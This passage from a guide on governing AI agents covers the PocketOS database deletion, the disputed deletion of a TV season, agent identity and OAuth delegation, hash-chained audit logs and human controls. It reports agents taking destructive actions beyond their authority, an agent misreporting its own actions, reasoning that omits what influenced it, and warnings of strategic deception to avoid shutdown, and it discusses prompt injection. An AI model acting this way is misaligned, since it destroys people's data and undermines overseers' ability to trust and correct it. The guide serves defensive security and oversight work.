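| The agent contacted Railway's API | Block the address, or pass requests through a checker that refuses deletions | The request never arrives |
| Railway deleted the volume at once | Delay the deletion by 48 hours | Someone undoes it |
| The backups seemed to disappear with the volume | Keep a recent copy elsewhere, under different credentials | PocketOS loses hours of data instead of months |

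The first limit is the least practical because coding agents run into errors constantly, and one that stopped at every error would be of little use. The six agencies recommend that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person, but someone still has to define which cases are uncertain. A rule that covered only failed logins would be more practical.

Blocking Railway's address works only if the agent never needs Railway. If the agent also deployed code to staging there, its deployment and deletion requests would go to the same address, so a network rule couldn't distinguish them. Software that reads each request could block only the deletions.

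A cap on the rate of actions wouldn't have helped, because the agent needed only one action to cause the loss. In the formula, the largest loss per action was the entire database.

The narrower token looks like the best of these limits. It would have prevented the outage at no running cost, whatever the agent's reason for deleting the volume. But it depends on someone choosing the right token every time, and PocketOS's staff didn't know theirs was the wrong one, so the later limits matter as well.

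Railway has since changed the fifth step. Its *Changelog #0288*, dated 1 May 2026, announced that volumes deleted through the API now remain recoverable for 48 hours. Railway now delays the deletion of backups as well. The dashboard, the web page where people manage their projects, already had the delay for volumes. Abdelwahab explains that automated scripts had long relied on the API to carry out commands immediately. Because the agent also used the API, it bypassed a protection that Railway had built for people.

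A 48-hour delay would have been plenty for PocketOS, since Crane was publicly asking Railway for help within ten minutes. It might be too short for an archive that a company opens once a quarter. The delay should be at least as long as it would take someone to notice the data was gone, and the agent shouldn't be able to shorten it.

Abdelwahab also recommends that agents connect through Railway's Model Context Protocol server. Users log in through a browser and choose which projects the agent may reach, and the agent gets short-lived tokens, so none are left in a file. That would have removed the second step. An agent can still do harm with predefined tools, though. The one that took a stranger's place in the gym queue used an ordinary cancellation function. Abdelwahab therefore goes too far in writing that the server's predefined tools make it impossible for an agent to go rogue.

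### When the backup fails

A Swedish television production apparently had no working backup. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware relayed a report from the newspaper Aftonbladet about the reality show *The Challenge* (*Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*). Aftonbladet's sources said that the production company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted the finished season. TechRadar puts the loss at several hundred days of work (*Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show*). The broadcaster, TV4, moved the premiere from 22 November to 2027.

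The agent's role is in dispute. The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge* reports that TV4 at first said it knew nothing about an AI agent. Its programme director then denied that an agent had acted independently, and later that day TV4, citing its investigation, blamed "the human factor" at Mastiff, not AI. TV4 hasn't published the details, so the case is poor evidence of what agents do.

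Nobody disputes that the backup failed. According to Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent*, the programme director named this as a cause of the loss, along with human factors. The raw footage survived, so the editors can cut the season again, but this compensates for the deletion rather than reversing it, because the work will take months and the new edit won't be the same as the lost one.

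The hypothetical shop can easily test whether its backup works. Once a month, an employee restores the latest copy to a test machine, checks that all 200,000 customer records are there and notes how long the restore took. The employee should also try to delete a spare copy of the backup with the agent's credentials, so that the real backup is safe if the deletion succeeds.

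## Giving the agent an identity and limited authority

An agent needs its own credentials before an employee can use them to try to delete a spare backup. Many agents don't have their own. The quickest way to get an agent running is to give it an employee's login or a service account (an account for software) that other programs already use.

Suppose the shop's agent runs under the duty manager's login. If it pays a wrong refund, the payment system records that the manager paid it. To cut the agent off, the shop has to block that login, which also locks out the person responsible for dealing with the problem. A shared service account is little better. If the agent, a stock-counting script and the nightly sales report all use one account, an unexplained change could have come from any of them, and changing the password stops all three.

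*Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that people now commonly share their own credentials with agents. Doing so weakens *non-repudiation*, the ability to prove who did something even if they deny it. For example, a manager who paid a friend's false claim could blame the agent.

A fixed API key works for anyone who holds it, so it doesn't prove who is using it. The token that let Cursor delete PocketOS's database would also have worked for an attacker who obtained the file containing it.

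### From registration to retirement

The shop should instead treat the agent as a separate actor from setup until it is withdrawn. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how to do this with existing standards. It is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet.

First, the agent gets a unique identifier and a pair of cryptographic keys. Its software signs messages with the private key, and other systems check the signatures with the public key. The signatures are needed because any program could use the agent's identifier. SPIFFE, a widely used framework for identifying software, can issue such identities automatically. Before issuing one, the shop can also check that the agent is an approved version running in the right place.

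Someone also has to be accountable for the agent. IMDA would let an organisation tie an agent's identity to a person, a department or a supervising agent. A named person seems safest for a small organisation, because a department can easily end up with nobody taking responsibility, and a supervising agent needs an owner too.

The shop then enters the agent in a central register, where staff can see which agents exist and what each may do:

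| Register entry | The shop's support agent |
|---|---|
| Identifier | `support-agent` |
| Owner | Head of customer service |
| Acts for | The customer when it reads orders, the shop when it pays refunds |
| Tools | Order lookup, parcel tracking, refunds, replies, notes |
| Credentials | Five-minute tokens, each for one service |
| Next review | In three months, or when the owner changes jobs |

If the shop runs ten copies of the agent before Christmas, they can share this entry, but the shop still needs to tell them apart. OpenAI recommends combining identifiers for the agent's software, the running copy, the task, and often the session.

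The agent uses its identity to obtain short-lived tokens for particular jobs. A thief who steals a five-minute token at a random moment has two and a half minutes on average to use it. A program can still do harm in that time, so NIST also points to methods that tie a token to its owner's private key, which makes a stolen copy useless without the key. Kasselman and colleagues add that the language model must never have access to the credentials. The software around the model attaches them to each request, so a prompt injection can't make the model reveal them.

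When the shop retires the agent, it removes the agent's identity, keys and any accounts the agent held with other companies. NIST warns that agents may find and use orphaned credentials, so any left behind are a risk to the shop even if no human thief finds them.

### One request, step by step

OAuth is a widely used standard that lets people give software limited access to their accounts without sharing their passwords. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, RFC 8693, 2020) extends it so that a program can trade one token for another that suits a particular service. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) specifies how an agent obtains a token for a server that offers tools, and what that server must check.

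Suppose a customer wants to know what happened to an order:

1. Customer 7731 signs in to the shop's website. The shop's authorisation server, which issues its tokens, gives the website a token that identifies the customer.
2. The agent's software sends the authorisation server two tokens, one for the customer and one for itself, and asks to read orders.
3. The server checks both tokens and whether this agent may act for this customer. It then issues a new token for the order service.
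4. The agent's software sends the order service its request with the new token attached.
5. The order service checks the token and returns only this customer's orders.

The new token might contain the following:

```
{
  "iss":   "shop-login",
  "sub":   "customer-7731",
  "act":   { "sub": "support-agent" },
  "aud":   "order-service",
  "scope": "orders:read",
  "exp":   1796465100
}
```

The issuer (`iss`) is the authorisation server, which signs the token so that nobody can alter it unnoticed. The subject (`sub`) is the customer, and the actor (`act`) is the agent. The audience (`aud`) is the only service that should accept the token, and the scope is what the token permits. The expiry time (`exp`) is 10:05 UTC on 5 December 2026, written in seconds since 1970. In practice, the issuer and audience are usually web addresses.

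The order service has to check both the customer's name and the agent's. Customer 7731 may change their own delivery address on the website, but the agent may not change anyone's. If the service checked only the customer's name, it would let the agent change the address.

This protection is easy to lose. If the agent's software sends only the customer's token in the second step, Jones and colleagues call the result *impersonation*, because the order service can't distinguish the agent from the customer. Even when the software sends both tokens, the authorisation server can choose whether to put both names in the new one. Kasselman and colleagues also put the agent's name in a different field, `client_id`, so a service that looks only at `act` could mistake the agent's request for the customer's own. The shop should send a few test requests and check which names the order service receives.

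Under the Model Context Protocol, a server must reject tokens issued for any other service, and it must not pass on the tokens it receives. If an order service needs a courier's records, for example, it has to get a new token. Without these rules, a weakness in one service would give an attacker access to the next.

For refunds, Kasselman and colleagues recommend *transaction tokens*, which carry the details of one transaction through a company's internal systems. Someone who stole the token for a $30 refund couldn't use it to issue a $100 refund.

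The protocol has two weak points. Authorisation is optional, so an agent can use the protocol without anyone checking its tokens. Permissions can also accumulate. When a token lacks a permission, the server can list what the request needs, and the agent should then ask for that as well as everything it requested before. The agent keeps the permissions it still needs, but it may start a session by reading one order and end it with far broader access. The shop can prevent this by starting again with a new token for each ticket.

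### No more rights than the user

IMDA's rule of thumb is that users shouldn't be able to give an agent more rights than they have themselves. The agent has limits of its own too, so its rights on any request are the intersection of the two sets, meaning only what appears in both:

```
rights for this request = user's rights ∩ agent's own limits
```

Suppose the support agent creates a sub-agent to track a parcel. The sub-agent's rights are the intersection of its own limits and the rights that the support agent has for this request:

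| | Read orders | Track parcels | Change address | File a claim with the courier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer 7731 | Own | Own | Own | No |
| Support agent's own limits | Any customer | Any customer | No | No |
| **Support agent acting for 7731** | **7731 only** | **7731 only** | **No** | **No** |
| Sub-agent's own limits | No | Any customer | No | Any customer |
| **Sub-agent acting for 7731** | **No** | **7731 only** | **No** | **No** |

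The support agent's own limits give it two rights over each of 200,000 customers, or 400,000 in total. When it acts for customer 7731, it has only two of those rights, and the sub-agent has one. The sub-agent's own limits allow it to file a claim with the courier, but it can't do so here because neither the customer nor the support agent could pass on that right. Adding more sub-agents to the chain can't give the last one more rights than the first.

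The authorisation server has to apply this rule when it issues each token. A token can list every earlier agent in the chain, but Jones and colleagues specify that services must ignore those agents when deciding on access. A broad request can also give an agent more authority than it needs. A token with two permissions at two services grants all four combinations, so an agent that needs to read orders and write notes might also be able to write orders. Requesting a separate token for each service is safer.

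The intersection rule would have helped with the hypothetical patching agent that deleted firewall logs for someone outside the privileged IT group. That person had no right to delete logs, so the agent wouldn't have had that right when acting for them. The rule helps less when an attacker hides instructions in an email to a senior manager, because the agent has the manager's rights when it reads them.

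The rule doesn't apply to paying refunds. Customers can request refunds but can't issue them, so an agent with only a customer's rights couldn't issue them either. When the agent pays a refund, it acts for the shop, in its own name and within the shop's caps. IMDA recommends recording the capacity in which an agent acts, and the shop should give the agent a separate token for each capacity. The payment system would still check the customer's token to confirm that the order is theirs.

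### When there is more than one user, agent or company

Suppose the shop adds an agent to a group chat for staff. The manager is allowed to see sales figures and salaries, while a trainee is allowed to see only sales figures. If the manager asks about salaries and the agent uses the manager's access rights, the trainee can read the answer. In a shared chat, the agent should use only information that everyone present is allowed to see, and it needs separate memories for private conversations. IMDA notes that today's login systems are usually designed for a single user and work poorly for agents that serve several.

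Even then, combining permitted facts can reveal a forbidden one. If only one person works at the warehouse, a trainee who is allowed to see its staff list and total wage bill can work out that person's salary. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how a company should decide who may see such combined answers. The intersection rule doesn't settle this, because it checks each right separately.

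Long chains of agents are hard to verify. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that token exchange has no common rules for preserving or checking the record of who passed authority to whom. It proposes six formats that differ in how much of the chain they disclose. Disclosing the full chain helps an investigator, but it also shows every recipient how a company organises its work.

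Authority can also last longer than the token that granted it. Exchanging a token doesn't link the new one to the old one, so cancelling the old one may leave the new one working. Suppose the support agent gets a five-minute token just before the customer signs out. Just before it expires, the agent exchanges it for a five-minute token for a sub-agent, which does the same for another sub-agent just before its own token expires. The last token expires almost 15 minutes after the customer signed out. The shop can prevent this by never letting a new token expire later than the one it came from.

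But some tasks have to outlast the session. A customer might ask the agent to watch a late parcel until Friday. The authorisation server could issue a refresh token, a longer-lived credential for getting new tokens while the customer is away, but the shop would then have to protect thousands of them. It makes more sense here for the agent to act on the shop's behalf, with permission to track only that parcel until Friday.

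If the agent later needs something only the customer can approve, the authorisation server can send a request to the customer's phone. Kasselman and colleagues insist on involving that server because a "yes" typed into a chat does not by itself authorise anything. They admit the existing method for such requests works poorly when an agent needs approval halfway through a task.

One company's login works at another only if the two have agreed to trust it. Kasselman and colleagues describe a two-stage exchange in which the shop's server gives the agent a signed grant, and the courier's server accepts the grant and issues its own token. The courier needs to know that the shop authorised the request and which parcel it concerns, but not who bought the teapot.

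A customer's own AI assistant that signs in with the customer's password may be the hardest visitor for the shop to handle. NIST says businesses may struggle to tell such an agent from a person, and that work on credentials for consumers' agents is at an early stage. The shop could offer these assistants an OAuth login with narrow permissions, but people will use it only if it is at least as easy as sharing a password.

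### Company identity systems and decentralised credentials

Most companies already have an identity provider, the system that manages employees' logins, and can extend it to agents. IMDA gives Microsoft's Entra Agent ID as an example. An extension to the Model Context Protocol lets a company's identity provider decide who may use which tool servers, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. The company can then see its agents in one place and remove an agent's access when its owner leaves.

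Critics object that this works well only inside one company. In a comment below NIST's post, the identity firm Hushmesh argues that anyone who accepts another company's agent also has to trust that company's staff, servers and key management, and that these dependencies accumulate when several companies' agents work together. Hushmesh develops an alternative, but the objection is sound. If someone broke into the courier's identity provider, the shop would receive valid tokens from the wrong agents.

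A central provider is also bad for privacy. If it issues a new token for every job, its records can show which systems each employee's agent used and when, including any systems used for medical leave or complaints about managers.

With decentralised credentials, an agent carries a signed statement that others can check against the issuer's public key, without needing an account with the issuer or a shared identity provider. The credential might confirm that the shop authorised the agent to track one parcel. Some formats allow *selective disclosure*, which lets the holder reveal only some of the facts in a credential. One such format, in the IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth) Internet Drafts*, was still a draft in April 2026.

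Much of the support comes from companies that sell or build such systems. SpruceID's *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), a response to NIST, draws on the company's own work on credentials and digital wallets. Elsewhere, SpruceID overstates what cryptographic attribution can do when it argues that it ensures every action traces back to a responsible party. A valid signature shows which key someone used, but the key may have been stolen, and the courier still has to decide whose signatures to trust.

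Withdrawing a decentralised credential can be harder too. If the courier checks only the signature, it won't find out that the shop cancelled the credential an hour ago. It could also check a list of cancellations, but then it depends on the shop's systems again, and the shop may be able to see when each check happens.

Decentralised credentials don't guarantee privacy either. An agent that uses the same identifier everywhere lets companies match their records of what its owner does. Using a different identifier for each company prevents this, but also prevents the companies from warning each other about an agent that misbehaves.

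The shop has little reason to use anything but a company identity system for its own systems. The case for decentralised credentials is stronger when agents from many companies interact without prior agreements. The two approaches can work together, and even *Re* (astral100, 2026), a pseudonymous comment urging NIST to add decentralised identifiers, presents them as a complement to company systems.

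### Where the standards stand

No finished standard covers all of this. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, published *Identity Management for Agentic AI* in October 2025. IMDA refers readers to it for a fuller account of the problems agents create for current identity systems.

Booth and colleagues opened NIST's consultation in February 2026. They ask, for example, whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for a task, and how to set least privilege when nobody can fully predict what the agent will need. Possible building blocks include OAuth, SPIFFE and the Model Context Protocol. The project would sensibly start with agents inside companies, but it would leave the hardest case, external agents from untrusted sources, for later.

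The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a November talk. NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, has since released a summary of the responses and now takes comments on a rolling basis. The project's page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, uses "SI", for superintelligence, where the paper used "AI".

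NIST's post also draws on the responses and concludes that companies should build on existing identity standards. It criticises fixed keys, overly broad access and too much reliance on human approval. The centre plans to demonstrate how commercially available products can be used to identify and authorise agents, and eventually to publish a practice guide.

NIST ran a separate consultation on agent security. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) found that companies including Okta and Cloudflare supported unique agent identities. Respondents broadly agreed that NIST's current digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents. Several of them sell identity products, so their support for more identity management is unsurprising.

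An IETF working group on software identity has adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, and by September 2026 a new version under the group's own name had replaced it. The draft is now more than a private proposal, but it is still not a standard. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, written by supporters of the draft, argues that the necessary standards mostly exist and people need to put them together.

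They are largely right about a single agent acting for a single user, as in the order lookup, but less convincing about delegation. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) finds that there is no consistent way to represent agents acting for others across different kinds of token. That proposal, the one by Prasad and colleagues, and *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) address parts of the problem, but all three began as individual drafts.

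The Model Context Protocol is changing quickly too. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes the July revision as one of the most significant so far and reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's developer kits. The download figure shows how widely developers use the protocol, but not how many turn on its optional authorisation.

The shop can launch with token exchange and the July revision if it handles tokens in one component that it can replace when the standards change. It should be slower to let sub-agents create further sub-agents, or to accept agents from companies it has no agreement with, because a mistake in either case could give a stranger's agent access the shop didn't mean to grant.

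## Recording actions so that they can be traced

The token that lets the shop's agent act for a customer expires after five minutes, but months later someone may question what the agent did with it. The shop can answer only from a record it made at the time. In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) say people should be able to reconstruct the data, model version and approvals involved, among other things.

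### What an entry should contain

An ordinary software log might contain only the time and "refund issued, $85". For an agent, each entry should also show which agent and version acted, for whom, under what authority, on what input, with which tool and parameters, with what result, and who approved it. An entry for an $85 refund could look like this:

| Field | Example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
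| `entry`, `time` | 4, 10:14:15 UTC on 1 December 2026 | Which action was this, and when did it happen? |
| `request` | r-6120 | Which customer request was it part of? |
| `parent_entry` | 3 | Which earlier step led to it? |
| `agent`, `version`, `copy` | support-agent, 15, copy 3 | Which agent acted? |
| `parent_agent` | None | Did another agent hand over the work? |
| `acting_for` | The shop | On whose behalf did it act? |
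| `authority` | Token t-88, refund rule 12 | What permitted the action? |
| `input` | Reference to the stored text | What had the model read? |
| `tool`, `parameters` | Refund, order A-517, $85 | What did it try to do? |
| `decision`, `approver` | Allowed, approval not required | Who or what let it happen? |
| `result` | Paid, payment p-3391 | What actually happened? |

The version number should change whenever the shop changes the model, the instructions or the tools, because any of these can change the agent's behaviour. The recorded input should include everything the model received, such as the customer's email, the shop's instructions and the results of earlier calls. Otherwise an instruction injected into a courier's reply would not appear in the record.

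The approver field in the record of a refund should never be blank, because a blank could mean either that nobody had to approve the refund or that the software failed to record who did.

### Reconstructing a wrong refund

Suppose the shop's accountant notices that customer 7731 received $85 for a tea set that the courier had delivered. The accountant searches for the request number and finds five entries, shortened here:

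| Entry | Time | Who acted | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:14:02 | Website, for customer 7731 | Open a ticket | "My mug hasn't arrived" |
| 2 | 10:14:05 | support-agent, version 15 | Look up the customer's orders | A-501: mug, $30. A-517: tea set, $85 |
| 3 | 10:14:09 | parcel-agent, for support-agent | Track order A-501 | Lost |
| 4 | 10:14:15 | support-agent, version 15 | Refund order A-517, $85 | Paid under rule 12, approval not required |
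| 5 | 10:14:20 | support-agent, version 15 | Email the customer | "We have refunded your order" |

The customer complained about the mug, the lookup returned the right orders, and the sub-agent tracked the right parcel. The mistake came between the third and fourth entries, when the support agent requested a refund for the tea set instead of the mug. The payment system allowed it because the tea set order also belonged to this customer, had not been refunded before, and cost less than the $100 limit.

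The shop overpaid by $55, and no refund is recorded for the mug, so the customer could still claim another $30. To prevent a repeat, the payment system could block a lost-parcel refund unless the courier has reported that same order lost. The shop can also search the log for other requests in which version 15 tracked one order and refunded another.

Suppose the third entry lacks its parameters and records only that parcel-agent tracked something and got the answer "lost". The accountant can no longer tell whose mistake led to the refund. The courier may have correctly reported the mug lost, in which case the support agent confused the orders. Or parcel-agent may have tracked the tea set, and the courier wrongly reported it lost. The shop would need to change its payment rule in the first case and complain to the courier in the second.

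### Recording outside the agent

The checker that allows or blocks each tool call is a good place to record the call, because it receives the exact parameters and the tool's reply. The agent's own account may be wrong, as the gym-booking agent's was. The checker should record blocked calls too, since 20 refused attempts to open other customers' records would be good evidence of an attack.

A crash just after a payment could leave no log entry for money that has already been sent. To prevent this, the checker can record the attempt before it contacts the payment system, then add the result as a second entry with the same number. If the log stops working, the shop should stop refunds but let the agent keep answering questions about delivery times.

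The checker can't record a call that bypasses it, so the shop also needs an independent record of refunds. If the log contains 200 refunds for a day and the bank statement contains 201, a person or program paid one without going through the checker. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners likewise recommend several independent monitoring systems that compare agents' reports with system logs.

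The log should be on a separate system where the checker can add entries but can't change or delete them. The six agencies advise against giving agents any write access to logs, and want a person to review every request to delete them. IMDA wants organisations to ensure that nobody can delete the record of an agent's failures. The duty manager shouldn't be able to edit the log either, since it also records the refunds the manager approved.

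All the systems involved need to set their clocks from the same source. If the payment system's clock ran eight seconds slow, it would record the $85 refund at 10:14:07, two seconds before the courier's answer. An investigator might then conclude that the agent had paid without checking. The `parent_entry` field gives some protection because it preserves the order of the steps even when the clocks differ.

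### How a hash chain reveals a change

Someone with enough access may still alter the log, so the shop needs a way to detect changes. A *hash* is a short value that a program calculates from some data. In a *hash chain*, the program calculates each entry's hash from its contents and the previous entry's hash, so every hash depends on all the entries before it.

Here is a toy version. Start with 11. For each refund, multiply the previous hash by 7, add the amount in dollars and keep the last two digits:

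| Entry | Original refund | Original hash | Refund after tampering | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30 | 07 | $30 | 07 |
| 2 | $90 | 39 | $30 | 79 |
| 3 | $20 | 93 | $20 | 73 |

Suppose an employee changes the second refund from $90 to $30 to hide an overpayment. An auditor who recalculates the second hash gets 79, but the log contains 39. If the employee replaces that hash too, the third one no longer matches. The employee would have to recalculate every later hash, after which the chain would look consistent again.

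The only remaining sign of tampering would be the final hash, which would be 73 instead of 93. Someone could notice the difference only if they had kept a copy of the original hash where the employee couldn't alter it. If the shop sends the latest hash to its outside accountant every hour, the employee can rewrite at most an hour's entries without being caught.

The toy hash is easy to fool because a refund of $190 would give the same second hash as one of $90. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which make it infeasible to find a different entry with the same hash. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes an authorisation system that runs on a separate machine from the agent. The system uses SHA-256 and numbers the entries. Its verification tool recalculates the chain from the start and reports the first break, and whether an entry is missing or its contents have changed. The system also gives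 operators the latest hash to store elsewhere.

*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes putting hashes on a blockchain and keeping sensitive records off it. According to the paper, other methods, such as a trusted timestamping service or an append-only log, may give similar protection under different trust assumptions. A blockchain could be useful when several companies need a shared record and none trusts the others to keep it. The shop can get most of the benefit by emailing the hashes to its accountant every hour.

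A hash chain protects only what the checker wrote. It can't show whether an entry was accurate when it was written or whether any actions went unrecorded.

### Common formats

If the shop and the courier use different names for the same fields, an investigator has to translate between them. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does, and IMDA suggests it for tracing agents. It groups the work done for one request into a *trace*. Each operation within the trace is a *span*, which can carry the identifier of the span that led to it. The trace and this identifier correspond closely to the `request` and `parent_entry` fields in the shop's log.

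OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* extends the standard to agents. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists standard fields, including `gen_ai.agent.id` for an agent's unique identifier and `gen_ai.agent.name` for its human-readable name. Greptime (2026), a database company, describes how the conventions have grown to cover details of tool calls and the Model Context Protocol. The conventions were still in development in May 2026, so the shop should record which version it uses and expect some field names to change. The shop will also need its own fields for details such as refund rule 12.

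Companies often use tracing tools to find slow or faulty software, and many keep only a sample of traces to save money. A sample is enough to find a slow database, but settling a dispute requires the trace of the disputed action. If the shop kept a random tenth of its traces, it would have no record of about nine refunds in ten. It can safely sample the traces of questions about delivery times, but it should keep the trace of every refund.

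### What a model's written reasoning is worth

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and the shop should keep this text when it is available. In the refund example, a line such as "the tea set is lost, so I'll refund it" would quickly show an investigator that the agent had confused the two orders.

A model's written reasoning may leave out what influenced its answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When the models used a hint to reach their answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39 per cent. Those are old models and the percentages may not hold for newer ones, but the result is a good reason not to treat written reasoning as a full explanation.

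In 2026, the six agencies warned that some AI systems have shown a capacity for strategic deception, which can include misrepresenting their actions to avoid being shut down. Jenkins and colleagues warned the same year that an agent's confident narrative can lead a supervisor to trust it too readily. Explanations that a model writes after the event, like Cursor's after it deleted the PocketOS database, are even weaker evidence.

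A better way to find the cause is to rerun the task with one thing changed. Using a dummy payment system, the shop could run version 15 on the stored input 20 times, then another 20 times with the tea set listed before the mug. If the agent refunded the tea set in nine of the first 20 runs and none of the second 20, the order of the list would be a likely cause. One run of each wouldn't be enough, because the same input can lead to different actions. The shop needs the exact version and input, so it may be unable to run the test if the model's supplier has withdrawn that version.

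### Long logs, outside tools and stolen identities

At five entries per request, the shop's agent produces 5,000 entries a day. If each takes up one kilobyte, a year's entries would take up about 1.8 gigabytes. The text that the model reads is much larger because the software sends the whole conversation again at every step. Suppose the instructions take up 10 kilobytes and each of eight tool calls adds another 2. Storing the full text for all nine steps would take 162 kilobytes per request. Storing each new piece of text once, and the instructions once per version, would take only about 16 kilobytes per request.

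Finding the important entries is harder than storing them. Reading 5,000 entries at one a minute would take 83 hours. The six agencies warn that much of the data in agents' logs is repetitive or superfluous, and Greptime reports that recording every message as a separate event made long conversations "painful to query". Recording details in separate fields lets the shop search for refunds above $80 or calls that the checker blocked. The same fields can be used to trigger live alerts. IMDA recommends prioritizing high-risk actions such as payments and changes to databases.

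Tools may also act outside the shop's view. The log shows that the courier answered "lost", but not how the courier reached that answer. Jenkins and colleagues point out that another organisation may control the logs an investigator needs. The shop can send its request number with each query and ask the courier to store it. Its contract can also require the courier to keep those records and produce them in a dispute. A large courier may refuse a small shop's requests. The shop should then record the answer as the courier's claim and be more careful about paying refunds based on it.

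Chains of agents make this problem worse. In the six agencies' example, separate agents plan a task, retrieve information and carry out a payment, and their fragmented logs make it hard to tell which one caused an error. If five agents worked on a task and each independently had a 95 per cent chance of keeping a usable log, all five logs would be usable only 77 per cent of the time. The agencies recommend a unified log of all exchanges between agents, which would avoid some of this loss. But even a complete log doesn't establish who is responsible. Jenkins and colleagues want records to show who controlled each part of the work and when someone could have intervened.

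An attacker who steals the support agent's credentials can produce log entries with the right name and a valid signature. The other fields are harder to fake, so a fraudulent refund might come from an unknown copy of the agent or carry a request number that matches no ticket on the website. The shop can compare refunds with tickets every night and investigate any refund without a matching ticket.

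This comparison won't catch an attacker who hijacks the real agent through a prompt injection, because the copy, token and ticket will all be genuine. The best evidence will be the malicious text in the `input` field. But nobody will think to read that field until they suspect the refund, so a good log is better at explaining this kind of attack than at detecting it.

### Full records and customers' privacy

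A log detailed enough to answer every question can easily become a second customer database. If the shop keeps the full text of 1,000 requests a day, it will hold 365,000 after a year. Many will contain addresses, and some will contain details the shop never asked for, such as a customer explaining that they missed a delivery because they were in hospital. The narrow limits on customer lookups won't protect customers' details if an attacker can read them in the log.

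Jenkins and colleagues describe a paradox in which the records that make an agent accountable can also become a form of surveillance. A medical agent, for instance, must be auditable, but its audit trail may contain intimate details about patients. Their suggestions include layered logs, role-based access, and different retention periods for routine data and evidence. These suggestions came from a three-day workshop with 30 experts in March 2026, so they are sensible directions for research more than tested solutions.

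The shop could divide its log like this:

| What it records | Who can read it | How long it stays |
|---|---|---|
| Tools, order numbers, amounts, rules, approvals and results | Managers and the accountant | As long as the shop needs its payment records |
| Customers' messages and other text the model read | An investigator working on a particular case | 90 days, or until a dispute ends |
| Passwords and full card numbers | Nobody | The shop never records them |

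*aiAuthZ* allows old messages to be deleted without breaking the hash chain, which is meant to reveal deletions. It calculates each entry's hash from the decision and a hash of the message, not from the encrypted message. When the retention period ends, the system erases the encrypted message, marks the entry as redacted and records the redaction in the chain. Anyone can still verify the chain without being able to recover the message from it.

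A hash can still reveal a short message. Someone who suspects that an erased field contained a particular phone number can hash that number and compare the result with the recorded hash, or try every possible number. Adding a long random value to the message before hashing prevents this, as long as the shop keeps that value secret and erases it along with the message.

Erasing text does leave the shop with less evidence. If the accountant found the wrong refund after 90 days, the customer's complaint about the mug would already have been erased. The third and fourth entries would still show that the agents had tracked one order and refunded another, so the shop could find the mistake but would struggle to prove what the customer had asked for.

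### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires logging only for high-risk AI systems. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* lists biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment and law enforcement among the high-risk uses. The requirement would probably cover an agent that screened the shop's job applicants, but probably not one that answers customers and pays small refunds.

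Three articles of the Act deal with logs. The Act distinguishes a system's provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, from its deployer, which uses it. A company that builds an agent for its own use can be both.

| Article | Whom it affects | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Providers | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
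| 19 | Providers | Keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployers | Keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months |

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires logs to cover events that help to identify risks and monitor the system's operation. It sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification systems, whose logs must include the start and end of each use and the people who verified the results. Companies with other high-risk systems must decide for themselves which fields they need. *Article 26* makes the six-month minimum for keeping logs subject to other laws, particularly on data protection. Financial institutions keep their logs under the rules for their own sector.

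None of these logging duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them but left the three articles unchanged. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The duties start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Machinery falls under its own sector's law instead.

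The rules apply to systems in use before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If the shop launched a hiring agent in November 2027, it could avoid the logging duties for years by not changing the design significantly. If it later replaced the agent's language model, it would have to decide whether that counted as a significant change.

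Six months may also be too short for the shop's own purposes. If the accountant checks January's refunds in September, a log kept only for the legal minimum could already be deleted.

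## Approving, pausing and stopping the agent

A log can explain a wrong refund, but only after the shop has paid it. To step in sooner, people need controls that work before the agent acts or while it is running. The shop could build in seven:

| Control | Example at the shop | What carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Approval point | A refund above $100 waits for an employee | All other work |
| Live alert | The duty manager's phone rings when refunds reach twice their usual pace | Everything, until someone responds |
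| Pause | The agent takes no further steps until the manager resumes it | Nothing, but open requests keep their place |
| Takeover | An employee answers an angry customer instead of the agent | The agent's other conversations |
| Withdrawal of credentials | The payment system rejects the agent's tokens | Work that needs no payments |
| Full shutdown | Every copy of the agent stops, along with everything it started | The website and the staff |
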